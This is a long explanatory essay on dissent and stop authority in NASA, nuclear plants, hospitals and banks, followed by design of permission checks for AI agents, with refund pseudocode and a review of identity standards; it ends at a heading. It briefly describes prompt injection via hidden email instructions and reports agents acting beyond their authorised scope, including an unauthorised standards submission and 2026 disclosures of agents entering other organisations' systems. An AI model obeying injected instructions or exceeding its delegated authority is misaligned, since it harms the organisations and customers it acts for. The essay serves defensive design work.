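George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy also disputed it. He thought Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".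 Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision without polling the engineers.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. Thiokol now said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that a second seal would hold if the first failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. NASA managers told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Soon afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III issue that his level had resolved. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said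 he would not have launched if he had known.

In practice, Thiokol could have stopped the launch that night, because Hardy would not go ahead without its agreement. But the company's managers held that power, not its engineers. Boisjoly accepted this arrangement, and told the commission that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide. It failed mainly because the people with authority to launch never heard the engineers' advice. A rule that any unresolved safety objection must go to Level II would have taken the decision away from Reinartz and Mulloy, and the engineers would not have needed a veto.

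The other failure was a change in what the engineers had to prove. Normally a contractor had to show that its part was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could show that the joint would fail, since earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely, so Thiokol's managers reversed their position. But when an accident would be far worse than a day's delay, even a small chance of one justifies waiting. The engineers only needed to show that the risk was high enough to justify the delay.

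The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

A separate objection on the morning of the launch failed because it was unclear. Ice had formed on the launch pad, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, didn't know whether it would hit the vehicle. The president of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff at the site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a request to stop. The commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it criticised NASA for again expecting a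 contractor to prove danger. The ice did not cause the accident, but the misunderstanding is a good reason to make objectors answer "go" or "no-go" before they explain.

### Technical authority after Columbia

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent NASA safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office in 1986 but did not give its head that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

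The board was investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality. Safety staff often accepted serious risks without evidence, and the engineers who assessed the foam strike had little direct connection to the managers running the mission.

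In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety office should hold one of "three keys" to a launch, with NASA and its operating contractor holding the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not consider this a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down flight preparations. The board also recommended a separate Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for all technical requirements and all waivers of them.

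The recommendation about waivers addressed a problem that had also existed before Challenger. In 1985 Mulloy placed a constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in 2003, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

NASA (2013) traces its current technical authority, and its protection for dissent, to the Columbia board. A NASA handbook (2023) distinguishes three kinds of authority, which are programmatic authority over missions, institutional authority over staff and facilities, and technical authority. The Chief Engineer, the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance and the Chief Health and Medical Officer each lead a line of technical authority in their own field.

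Under rules from 2008, described in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority's direction about its own requirements binds the programme. A programme manager who disagrees can ask for a higher-level review. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the dispute then rises one level in each line of authority. A technical authority can therefore hold a programme to a requirement until someone more senior decides, but it has no final veto.

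### How formal dissent works

An individual at NASA can also force a review. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* set three conditions for this in 2008. The disagreement must rest on a sound rationale, the person must judge it important enough for higher management to decide, and they must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. Thinking that another option is better, or that one would have done it differently, does not qualify.

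NASA renamed the process "Formal Dissent" in 2020. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a dissent can go up to the Administrator, who heads the agency, and the dissenter should not face retribution. Technical authorities are responsible for seeing the dissent through the process.

A formal dissent on the night before the Challenger launch would have gone above Reinartz, but somebody would have had to request it, and nobody spoke when he invited disagreement. A process that begins only on request depends on people's willingness to speak up, often late at night and in front of a customer or a boss.

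Technical authority is also not fully independent. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* applied the principle that people cannot grade their own work, but in some cases the project manager had to agree to the appointment of the engineer who would check the project. It also let an engineering authority serve as a project's systems engineering manager, subject to special provisions. NASA's Associate Administrator oversees both the missions and the technical authorities. Someone has to settle disputes between them, but the Associate Administrator also has to answer for delays.

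NASA reviewed the arrangement in 2018 and decided to keep the existing funding model and improve the dissent process (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). The follow-up *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) called for NASA to find gaps in independent funding, clarify the authorities' roles and tell staff how to escalate a dissent. These tasks suggest that, fifteen years after Columbia, some staff did not know how to use the dissent process.

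In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees published a letter of formal dissent against changes they said the White House had dictated. FLYING reported that the letter warned of a culture of fear that silences employees. The signatories are parties to the dispute, so the letter is not independent evidence that NASA punishes dissent. But if staff believe it does, many will keep quiet even if that belief is wrong.

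### Advice without command in the control room

US nuclear plants use an adviser who has no power to command. During the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and stopped a pump, which was dangerous because it cut back the emergency supply.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring plants to have a shift technical adviser, someone with an engineering education and training in how the plant behaves during an accident. The adviser helps the shift supervisor work out what is happening but does not operate the controls or direct the operators. The supervisor stays in command during an emergency, while the adviser, who isn't busy running the plant, can check whether the diagnosis is wrong.

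In 1985 the NRC also allowed plants to combine the role with that of a licensed senior operator. The combined role lets someone with engineering knowledge act on it, but that person may have less time to stand back and question the crew's assumptions.

In an emergency, section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations lets a plant depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the conditions is immediately apparent. Under section 50.54(y), at a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. An adviser without that licence can recommend a departure but can't approve one. If the plant departs from its technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence), it must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

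An adviser without command authority can still have a lot of influence. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker on 26 September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. His job was to report alerts to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch anything. As Weggemans recounts, Petrov told his superior that the system had malfunctioned, although he later put his confidence at about 50-50. The superior accepted this, and the message went up the chain of command. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows whether the Soviet leadership would have retaliated if Petrov had reported an attack, but the people above him were relying on his report.

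### Stop-work authority in factories and hospitals

Toyota lets ordinary workers stop its assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Because most pulls cause almost no disruption, Toyota can encourage workers to pull the cord for small doubts.

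Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, adapted this idea in 2002. Any employee who sees something likely to harm a patient must stop and raise an alert, which brings in a manager. Staff raised only a few alerts a month at first but hundreds a month several years later. Alerts probably increased because staff learned what to report and saw that managers acted on it, not because the hospital became more dangerous. An organisation that announces stop-work authority and then records no stops may therefore still have problems.

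Two experiments with nurses suggest why people don't use the power they have. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules barred such orders by telephone, yet 21 of the nurses were about to give the dose when the researchers stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a familiar drug and let nurses consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Both experiments are small and old, and the second changed more than one condition, so it can't show whether familiarity or consultation mattered more.

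Fear of reprisal also deters people. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, consultants surveyed its crew for the rig's owner, Transocean. Of those who responded, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the 2011 report of the US national commission on the spill.

Making it less burdensome for experts to stop or object seems more promising than recruiting braver people. Weggemans reviewed research on who defies a human authority or rejects a computer's output, and found that personality predicts this poorly.

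### Effective challenge in banking

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. A bank's validators check models that other employees have built. Like Thiokol's engineers, they may find a serious fault in something their employer wants to use.

For fifteen years, US regulators asked banks to give model validators authority as well as expertise. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called for "effective challenge" of models, based on incentives, competence and influence. Validators were generally supposed to have no stake in whether a model passed, and a bank could tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They needed the technical skill to find faults and explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to higher levels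 of the bank. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to bar the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until it had resolved them.

The guidance also proposed a good way to test validators' influence, by checking whether the bank had changed its models because of their findings. It warned against relying on a model's users within the bank to challenge it, since they are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

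The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and two other regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists other documents the regulators rescinded, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

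The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge. The people who perform it should have appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. But the new section on validation omits the earlier expectations that validators have explicit authority to escalate their findings and that banks bar seriously deficient models. It allows a bank to use a model before completing validation if the business need is urgent, while attending to the model's limitations and applying suitable controls, such as limits on its use.

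The new guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, says the regulators plan to request information about both kinds of AI.

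The 2011 conditions are also a useful checklist outside banking. Boisjoly was competent and had good reason to speak up, but he had too little influence once his managers stopped listening, so more training would not have helped.

### Setting the terms of a stop

Anyone who creates a power to stop an action has to decide who may use it, how long a stop may last, who may restart the action, how to protect people who object, and how to review emergency action. Suppose a water company lets an AI system adjust the amount of chlorine in the supply.

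The company could let every control-room operator and the on-call chemist stop the system. A stop should return the chlorine dosing pumps to the last rate that a chemist approved, because shutting them off could leave the water unsafe to drink. An unnecessary stop would then do little harm, so the company could give junior operators this power.

A time limit prevents one person's doubt from blocking an action permanently. Under one such limit, a nurse can hold a psychiatric patient for up to six hours, after which the patient is free to go unless someone with further authority has acted. A launch should instead stay stopped by default, because managers could wait out a stop that expired and let the countdown resume automatically. The water company might require a chemist to review each stop within four hours, but keep the approved rate until she has decided.

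A restart shouldn't require the agreement of the operator who stopped the system, because that would give the operator a lasting veto. But a manager whose bonus depends on using the system shouldn't make the decision either. US rules for offshore oil and gas leave the decision to the person with ultimate work authority on the facility, who must determine that the danger has passed and record the decision in writing. At the water company, the chief chemist could make this decision. AI companies that pause a training run also need to name the person who may resume it.

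Protection for objectors has to cover those who turn out to be wrong, since most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. The company should judge operators on what they could see at the time. It should also let them raise objections with someone other than their own manager, and have someone outside the department approve any discipline that follows a stop. Without these measures, formal protection may come too late. Thiokol moved McDonald out of his job after he testified about the Challenger launch, and reinstated him only after an outcry in Congress.

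Finally, the company needs a rule for emergencies in which the approved rate is itself dangerous, for example after sewage enters the supply. It could follow the nuclear rule and require a senior operator to approve any change to the dose in advance, then notify the regulator within an hour. An engineer who was not on duty should review the decision within a few days. If the engineer finds that someone noticed the sewage earlier and said nothing, the engineer should also ask what that person would have risked by speaking up.

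## Building the permission check into the system

The water company can require a senior operator to approve any emergency change to the chlorine dose. But if its AI system can send commands straight to the pumps, nothing enforces that rule. The company needs a check between the AI system and the pumps that blocks any change the operator has not approved.

Any AI agent that acts through tools needs a similar check before each action takes effect. The check should run outside the agent, in the service that carries out the action, because an agent that could edit its own permissions would have no real limits. Security engineers distinguish the policy decision point, which decides whether to permit an action, from the policy enforcement point, which lets the action through or blocks it.

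### The steps of the check

Suppose an online shop lets AI agents refund customers. Dana, a customer service adviser, starts an agent, which then acts for her. The head of customer service has delegated refunds of up to $500 to agents that work for advisers, and duty managers can approve larger ones. The shop's payment service runs this check whenever an agent requests a refund:

```
try_action(action, agent, person, approval):

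    # 1. Who is asking, and for whom?
    if agent or person cannot prove identity: refuse

    lock the spending record

    # 2. Does a current delegation cover this exact action?
    grant = find_grant(person, agent, action)
    if grant is missing, expired or revoked: refuse

    # 3. Is the action within the limits?
    within = action.amount <= grant.single_limit
             and grant.total_today + action.amount <= grant.daily_limit

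    if not within:
        # 4. Has the right person approved it?
        if approval is missing: hold, and ask grant.approver_role
        if approval.person does not hold grant.approver_role now: refuse
        if approval.person == person: refuse

        # 5. Does the approval fit this action, and is it still valid?
        if approval.fingerprint != fingerprint(action): refuse
        if approval has expired or been used: refuse

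    # 6. Carry the action out once, and record it
    reserve the amount, mark any approval as used, start the record
    unlock the spending record
    carry out the action
    add the result to the record
```

A refusal or a hold ends the check, unlocks the spending record and goes into the log.

The service has to identify both the agent and Dana. If the agent used Dana's password, nobody could tell afterwards which of them made a refund. The exact action includes the amount, the order and the card that will receive the money, so a delegation to refund the card that paid for an order doesn't cover a payment to a different card.

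The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from these details. If the agent changes the amount or the card after a duty manager has approved the refund, the fingerprint changes and no longer matches the approval. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from an industry group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a system that signed permissions and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to valid permissions. The solution was a single signature covering both.

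The log should record each refund and why the service permitted it. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* recommends recording what authority the agent claimed, under what conditions it used that authority, and where in the process the decision to act occurred. The payment service starts the record before it sends any money, so that a crash can't leave an unrecorded payment. If the bank doesn't reply, the amount should stay reserved until someone finds out what happened, because retrying could pay the customer twice.

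Bucci and Lu also want a system to refuse an action whenever it cannot complete the check, even during a network outage. This is a sensible default for refunds, which can wait. Bucci allows exceptions for emergencies and safety-critical systems if the designers justify them explicitly. At the water company, for example, a failed check should leave the pumps running at the last approved rate.

### Four older controls

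The check relies on four controls that are much older than AI agents.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions it needs for its work. A refund agent, for example, should not be able to open the payroll. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made least privilege one of eight design principles for secure systems in 1975, partly because it limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. The principle is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary programs, because an agent chooses its approach while it works. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, but they leave the question open.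 One reasonable approach is to start the agent with very few permissions and let it request others that expire after a single task.

Separation of duties comes from accounting. In a well-run office, one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the supplier. An employee who did all three could invent a supplier and pay himself. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial computer systems should enforce the same separation. Using two AI agents may not be enough to achieve it. If one agent proposes refunds and another running on the same model approves them, the same misleading email could fool both.

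Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the same action, as when a company's cheques need two signatures. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. If an agent proposed a $20,000 refund, separation of duties would let one manager approve it, while dual authorisation would mean the check also required approval from a second manager.

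Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it would otherwise end. It works only if notice of the withdrawal reaches the place where people use the permission. Card companies once sent shops printed lists of cancelled card numbers, and a thief could often keep using a stolen card until the next list arrived. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access, and warned that a system storing the result of an earlier check must update it when someone's authority changes.

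### Why a high score cannot replace permission

It can be tempting to combine all the conditions into one score. Suppose a system gives a weight of 0.4 to its confidence that a refund is correct, 0.3 to whether the refund matches company policy, and 0.3 to whether the agent has authority to make it. The system sends any refund that scores at least 0.65. If its confidence is 0.99, the refund fully matches the policy and the agent has no authority, the score is

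(0.4 × 0.99) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.696.

The system therefore sends a refund that nobody authorized it to make. High confidence may be a good reason to believe that the customer is owed the money, but it doesn't give the system the authority to send it, just as a surgeon's certainty doesn't replace a patient's consent.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, makes a general version of this argument and proposes a "Right-to-Act" protocol. Let *a* be an action and let *C*₁ to *C*ₙ be its required conditions, each of which is either met (1) or not met (0). The protocol permits *a* only if *C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every condition. A scoring system instead permits *a* when

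*w*₁*x*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ(*a*) ≥ *θ*,

where each *x* is a signal between 0 and 1, each *w* is its weight, and *θ* is the threshold. Lavi takes an action that fails one required condition and sets the other signals high enough to reach *θ*. The scoring system permits this action and the protocol does not, so the two are not equivalent.

The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold on their own. In the refund example, confidence and policy match can add up to at most 0.7, so a threshold of 0.75 would make authority essential. Lavi accounts for this by saying that weights can guarantee the result only if they turn the score into a hard constraint. But a constraint that depends on the weights is easy to break by accident when someone adjusts them, while an explicit rule would stay in place. If someone later moved 0.1 of the weight from authority to confidence, the other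 signals could reach 0.8, enough for refunds without authority to pass again.

Lavi's main example is an online platform whose AI system proposes to disable a user's account immediately. The account has repeated automated flags, resembles known malicious accounts and has a history of suspicious activity, and the model's confidence is high. A scoring system would disable the account because these signals together exceed its threshold. But the AI system has not sufficiently verified the context. The user's device may be compromised, or other users may have coordinated their reports against the account. Under the Right-to-Act protocol, this one failed condition prevents the suspension, and the system escalates the case or asks for more information.

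The platform presumably has the authority to suspend accounts, so the system in this example lacks knowledge rather than permission. The argument is less clear-cut here than in the refund example because an agent usually either has a delegation or doesn't, while verification is a matter of degree and someone has to decide how much is enough. Lavi leaves the choice of conditions to people who know the domain and acknowledges that not every decision is easy to reduce to yes-or-no conditions.

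Adding required conditions, like adding vetoes, also blocks more actions that would have been sound. Lavi responds by treating deferring, escalating and asking for information as normal results rather than errors. The paper argues for a design using an invented case and does not test it in the field, so it provides no evidence of how many wrongful suspensions the protocol would prevent, or how much abuse would continue while staff investigated the held cases.

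### Twenty refunds of $450

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If the shop's agent can refund up to $500 at a time, it can pay out $9,000 in twenty refunds of $450 without exceeding its limit. This could happen without the agent being malicious, for example if twenty customers found the same discount forum.

Suppose the shop adds a daily refund limit of $2,000. Four refunds bring the total to $1,800, and a fifth would bring it to $2,250, so the service holds that refund for a duty manager. The manager may find that all the customers bought the same faulty kettle and approve the rest, or may notice that the orders look fake.

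The details of the limit matter:

- The service must lock the spending record while it checks. Suppose the agent has already refunded $1,350 and two more requests for $450 arrive together. Without a lock, both could see a total of $1,350 and pass, taking the real total to $2,250.
- The total should cover every agent working under the same delegation. If each of ten agents had its own limit of $2,000, together they could refund $20,000.
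- A limit that resets at midnight allows $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after it. Adding up the previous 24 hours avoids this.
- The service should add up refunds on the same order, so that an agent can't avoid the $500 limit by splitting a $900 refund in two.

### Access mistaken for authority

A payment tool normally works for anyone with valid credentials, whether or not they have permission to make a particular payment. Bucci and Lu warn that without explicit controls, automated systems will be limited by what they *can* do instead of what they *may* do. An employee with too much access might hold back because she knows from training or common sense that a payment is not hers to make, but an organisation can't rely on an agent to do the same.

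People often create this problem by giving an agent their own login. In *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, Fisher (2026) lists credential sharing among the poor practices that early users of agents are repeating, along with long-lived access tokens, overly broad access and too many requests for human approval. Fisher warns that these practices "will only resurrect vulnerabilities" that specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate (quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*).

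One such vulnerability is the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its own legitimate power. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a company's system files. A user without access to the billing file named it as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

An AI agent can make the same mistake if a customer's email contains hidden instructions to send a refund to a stranger's card, an attack called prompt injection. The agent's credentials are genuine, but the check would still block the payment because the delegation covers only refunds to the card used for the order. If the hidden instructions led the agent to issue an undeserved $450 refund to the right card, the check would not block it, because the agent has permission to make such refunds and the check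 doesn't assess whether the customer deserves one.

Access without authority can also occur outside payment systems. Bucci recounts how an AI agent and a person wrote a formal draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft was about this gap between access and authority in the control of agents. They submitted it through an open route on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without the authorisation of the working group concerned.

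In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed more serious cases, in which their agents acted outside their authorised scope and got into other organisations' systems.

### Approvals that go out of date

A manager's approval may be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Bucci calls it "ghost execution" when an agent keeps acting on valid credentials after its task is over. Suppose Dana starts an agent one morning to refund customers for faulty kettles, and the shop ends the recall that afternoon. If the agent's credentials renew automatically overnight, it can keep refunding kettles the next day, because the renewal doesn't check whether anyone still wants the refunds.

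The person who delegated a task can also lose the ability to oversee it. Bucci proposes that systems track whether that person can still direct or stop the agent, using five states that range from normal to permanently incapacitated. An agent that pays bills for a man who develops dementia might keep making the payments he arranged earlier but stop accepting new instructions from him. This addresses a real problem, but a system that wrongly judged him impaired would take away control of his own money. Bucci acknowledges that the law has not settled who should have the authority to make that judgement.

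*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way to update an agent's permissions automatically. The principal sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. Within that ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence that it can be trusted under current conditions. For example, a firm may have tested a trading agent on the assumption that markets are fairly calm. If markets become chaotic, the tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, even though nobody has changed the agent. The system could then lower its trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. New evidence can restore or expand its authority, but never above the ceiling.

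Each time the agent's authority changes, a counter called the epoch goes up by one. Suppose the system approves a trade in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the trade goes out, the agent's limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point rejects the trade because its epoch is out of date, and the trade then needs a completely new authorisation. Because the epoch also changes when authority expands, some harmless trades will have to be checked again, which seems acceptable when a bad trade is expensive.

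Shajari builds on older work, including a model called usage control, in which a system keeps checking a permission while someone is using it. To this, Shajari adds a link between an agent's permissions and the evidence for trusting it. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker in a single domain. The software rejected outdated trades in the chosen scenarios, but the tests don't show that it would prevent losses in a real market. The design also depends on someone recording which assumptions each piece of evidence relies on.

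Even a check at the last moment leaves a small gap, because a manager may revoke a permission just as the agent uses it. Bucci and Lu recommend deciding in advance whether actions already under way may finish. In the refund check, a revocation that arrives before the service locks the record stops the refund. If it arrives afterwards, the refund goes ahead, and the shop may have to ask the customer for the money back.

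### Delegation chains that widen permission

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, which may pass part of that to a third. Each agent should receive no more permission than the previous agent was allowed to pass on. Security engineers call this narrowing of permission "attenuation". If the delegations in a chain have refund limits of $500, $300 and $1,000, the last agent may refund at most $300. Its permission should also end at the earliest expiry date in the chain and cover only the actions that every delegation allows.

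Bucci warns that many widely used systems do not enforce this at each link. Forbidding delegation altogether is not a good solution either. An agent that needs help but can't pass on a narrow permission may share its full credentials, which gives the helper more power and makes its actions harder to trace.

An agent can also gain too much power by combining delegations that are harmless on their own. Suppose one manager lets an agent add suppliers to the company's records, and another lets it pay suppliers on record. The agent can now invent a supplier and pay it, which is the fraud that separation of duties should prevent. Neither delegation is too broad, so checking each delegation separately will miss the problem. The company has to compare all the agent's permissions with a list of duties that no one should combine.

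### When records disagree about who decides

The check depends on the company knowing who may approve what. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that a company's descriptions of itself often conflict on this point. In the paper's invented example, a consumer goods company's pricing policy lets a country manager approve discounts of up to 10%. Larger discounts need the regional commercial director's approval, and those above 25% also need approval from finance.

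Shariff describes five ways in which practice could differ from the policy:

- The regional director is new, and sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor, who no longer has any authority over prices.
- Sales calculates discounts from the list price, while finance uses the invoice price after standard terms. If these are $100 and $80, a further $9 off is a 9% discount to sales but about 11% to finance, so they disagree about whether it needs the director's approval.
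- The official process requires staff to log a request before anyone approves it, but they often get urgent approvals by phone and fill in the log later.
- The pricing software still lists the previous director as the approver, so it would block the new one.
- The effect of a discount on profit appears only later, so the person approving it can't see it.

An AI agent that took its permissions from the pricing software would reject an approval from the person whom the policy puts in charge. Shariff wants companies to measure how far practice has drifted from policy before humans hand such decisions to an agent. They would compare decision logs with emails, map who consults whom, and interview staff. The results would feed into a score called the DNA-Coefficient, which would count as valid only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it. Shariff describes the method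 as unvalidated and had planned a pilot but not yet run it.

The comparison of logs and emails looks useful even without a score. An agent would learn from the 0.52 score in Shariff's sample record that something is wrong, but not who may approve the discount. The previous director has influence because everyone still asks her, but she no longer has formal authority over prices. The company should either formally delegate the decision to her or get staff to stop treating her advice as approval. The agent should hold any request on which the records conflict until the company has corrected the software and agreed on one definition of a discount.

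### Standards for agent identity and delegation

Much of the technology for the check already exists, but no widely adopted standard covers all of it. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which relies on an older standard, OAuth, for permissions. The table shows several standards and proposals that could support parts of the check. Its description of the gaps is mostly based on Bucci's analysis.

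| Standard or proposal | What it does | Gap for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running software an identity it can prove | Identity does not establish permission |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Does not authenticate or authorise anyone |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens that let software act within a set scope | Does not specify when the task itself should end |
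| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds details such as purpose to an OAuth request | Has no rules for revoking permission as the task changes |
| ZCAP and UCAN | Issue permissions that can only narrow as agents pass them on | Do not track whether the task is still wanted |
| AAuth | Makes the agent's task part of the protocol | Does not yet support narrowing at each step |
| AuthZEN | Sets a common format for requesting a policy decision | Needs other systems to supply facts about the person behind the agent |

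NIST is trying to show how organisations can use such standards together. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In the concept paper, which was open for comment from February to April, Booth and colleagues asked basic questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received about 650 emailed responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the agency starts this kind of work. Most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards rather than replace them.

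Fisher's post followed in August. One idea in the post, according to @IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, is a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves in advance. The system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. Approving every step can lead people to click "allow" without reading, and a flight plan would mean they don't have to.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. What an agent is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the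 record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

NIST intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but the notice for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration project as planned. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop identified revocation as needing more attention, because a compromised agent may have access to many connected services and isolating one computer may not stop it.

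The Decentralized Identity Foundation's documents are also still drafts, so an organisation that deploys agents now will have to write parts of the check itself, especially the cumulative limits and the rules for ending a task. Before relying on the check, the organisation can test it with twenty $450 refunds, an approval for a different card and a permission revoked a minute earlier.

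## Testing whether the human's authority is real

Sending twenty $450 refunds through the payment service tests whether it holds the fifth one for a duty manager, but not whether the manager looks at the orders before approving them. Even if an organisation builds the permission check correctly and names the right approver, someone else may still control what happens.

Suppose a council's benefits officer may reject any recommendation by fraud software to suspend a tenant's payments. The software firm chooses which facts appear on her screen. Her manager sets the number of cases she must finish in a day, and requires a written explanation for each rejection but only a click for each confirmation. If the manager also questions her rejections at the weekly team meeting, she will probably confirm nearly everything. She still has formal authority over the payments, but the firm and the manager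 have most of the real authority.

### Why approvers go along with the system

One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion even when it conflicts with one's training or with other information. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

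An explanation doesn't always help. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple but limited explanation.

Other approvers may doubt a recommendation but have reasons to accept it. Some fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right, and others work for an employer that wants speed. Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review.

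The pressure can be less obvious than a target. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those who received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias were no more likely to follow them than those who received recommendations from a system without that design. Participants also tended to put their company's interests above fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

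Some overseers have no power over the system they oversee. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Poland's job centres

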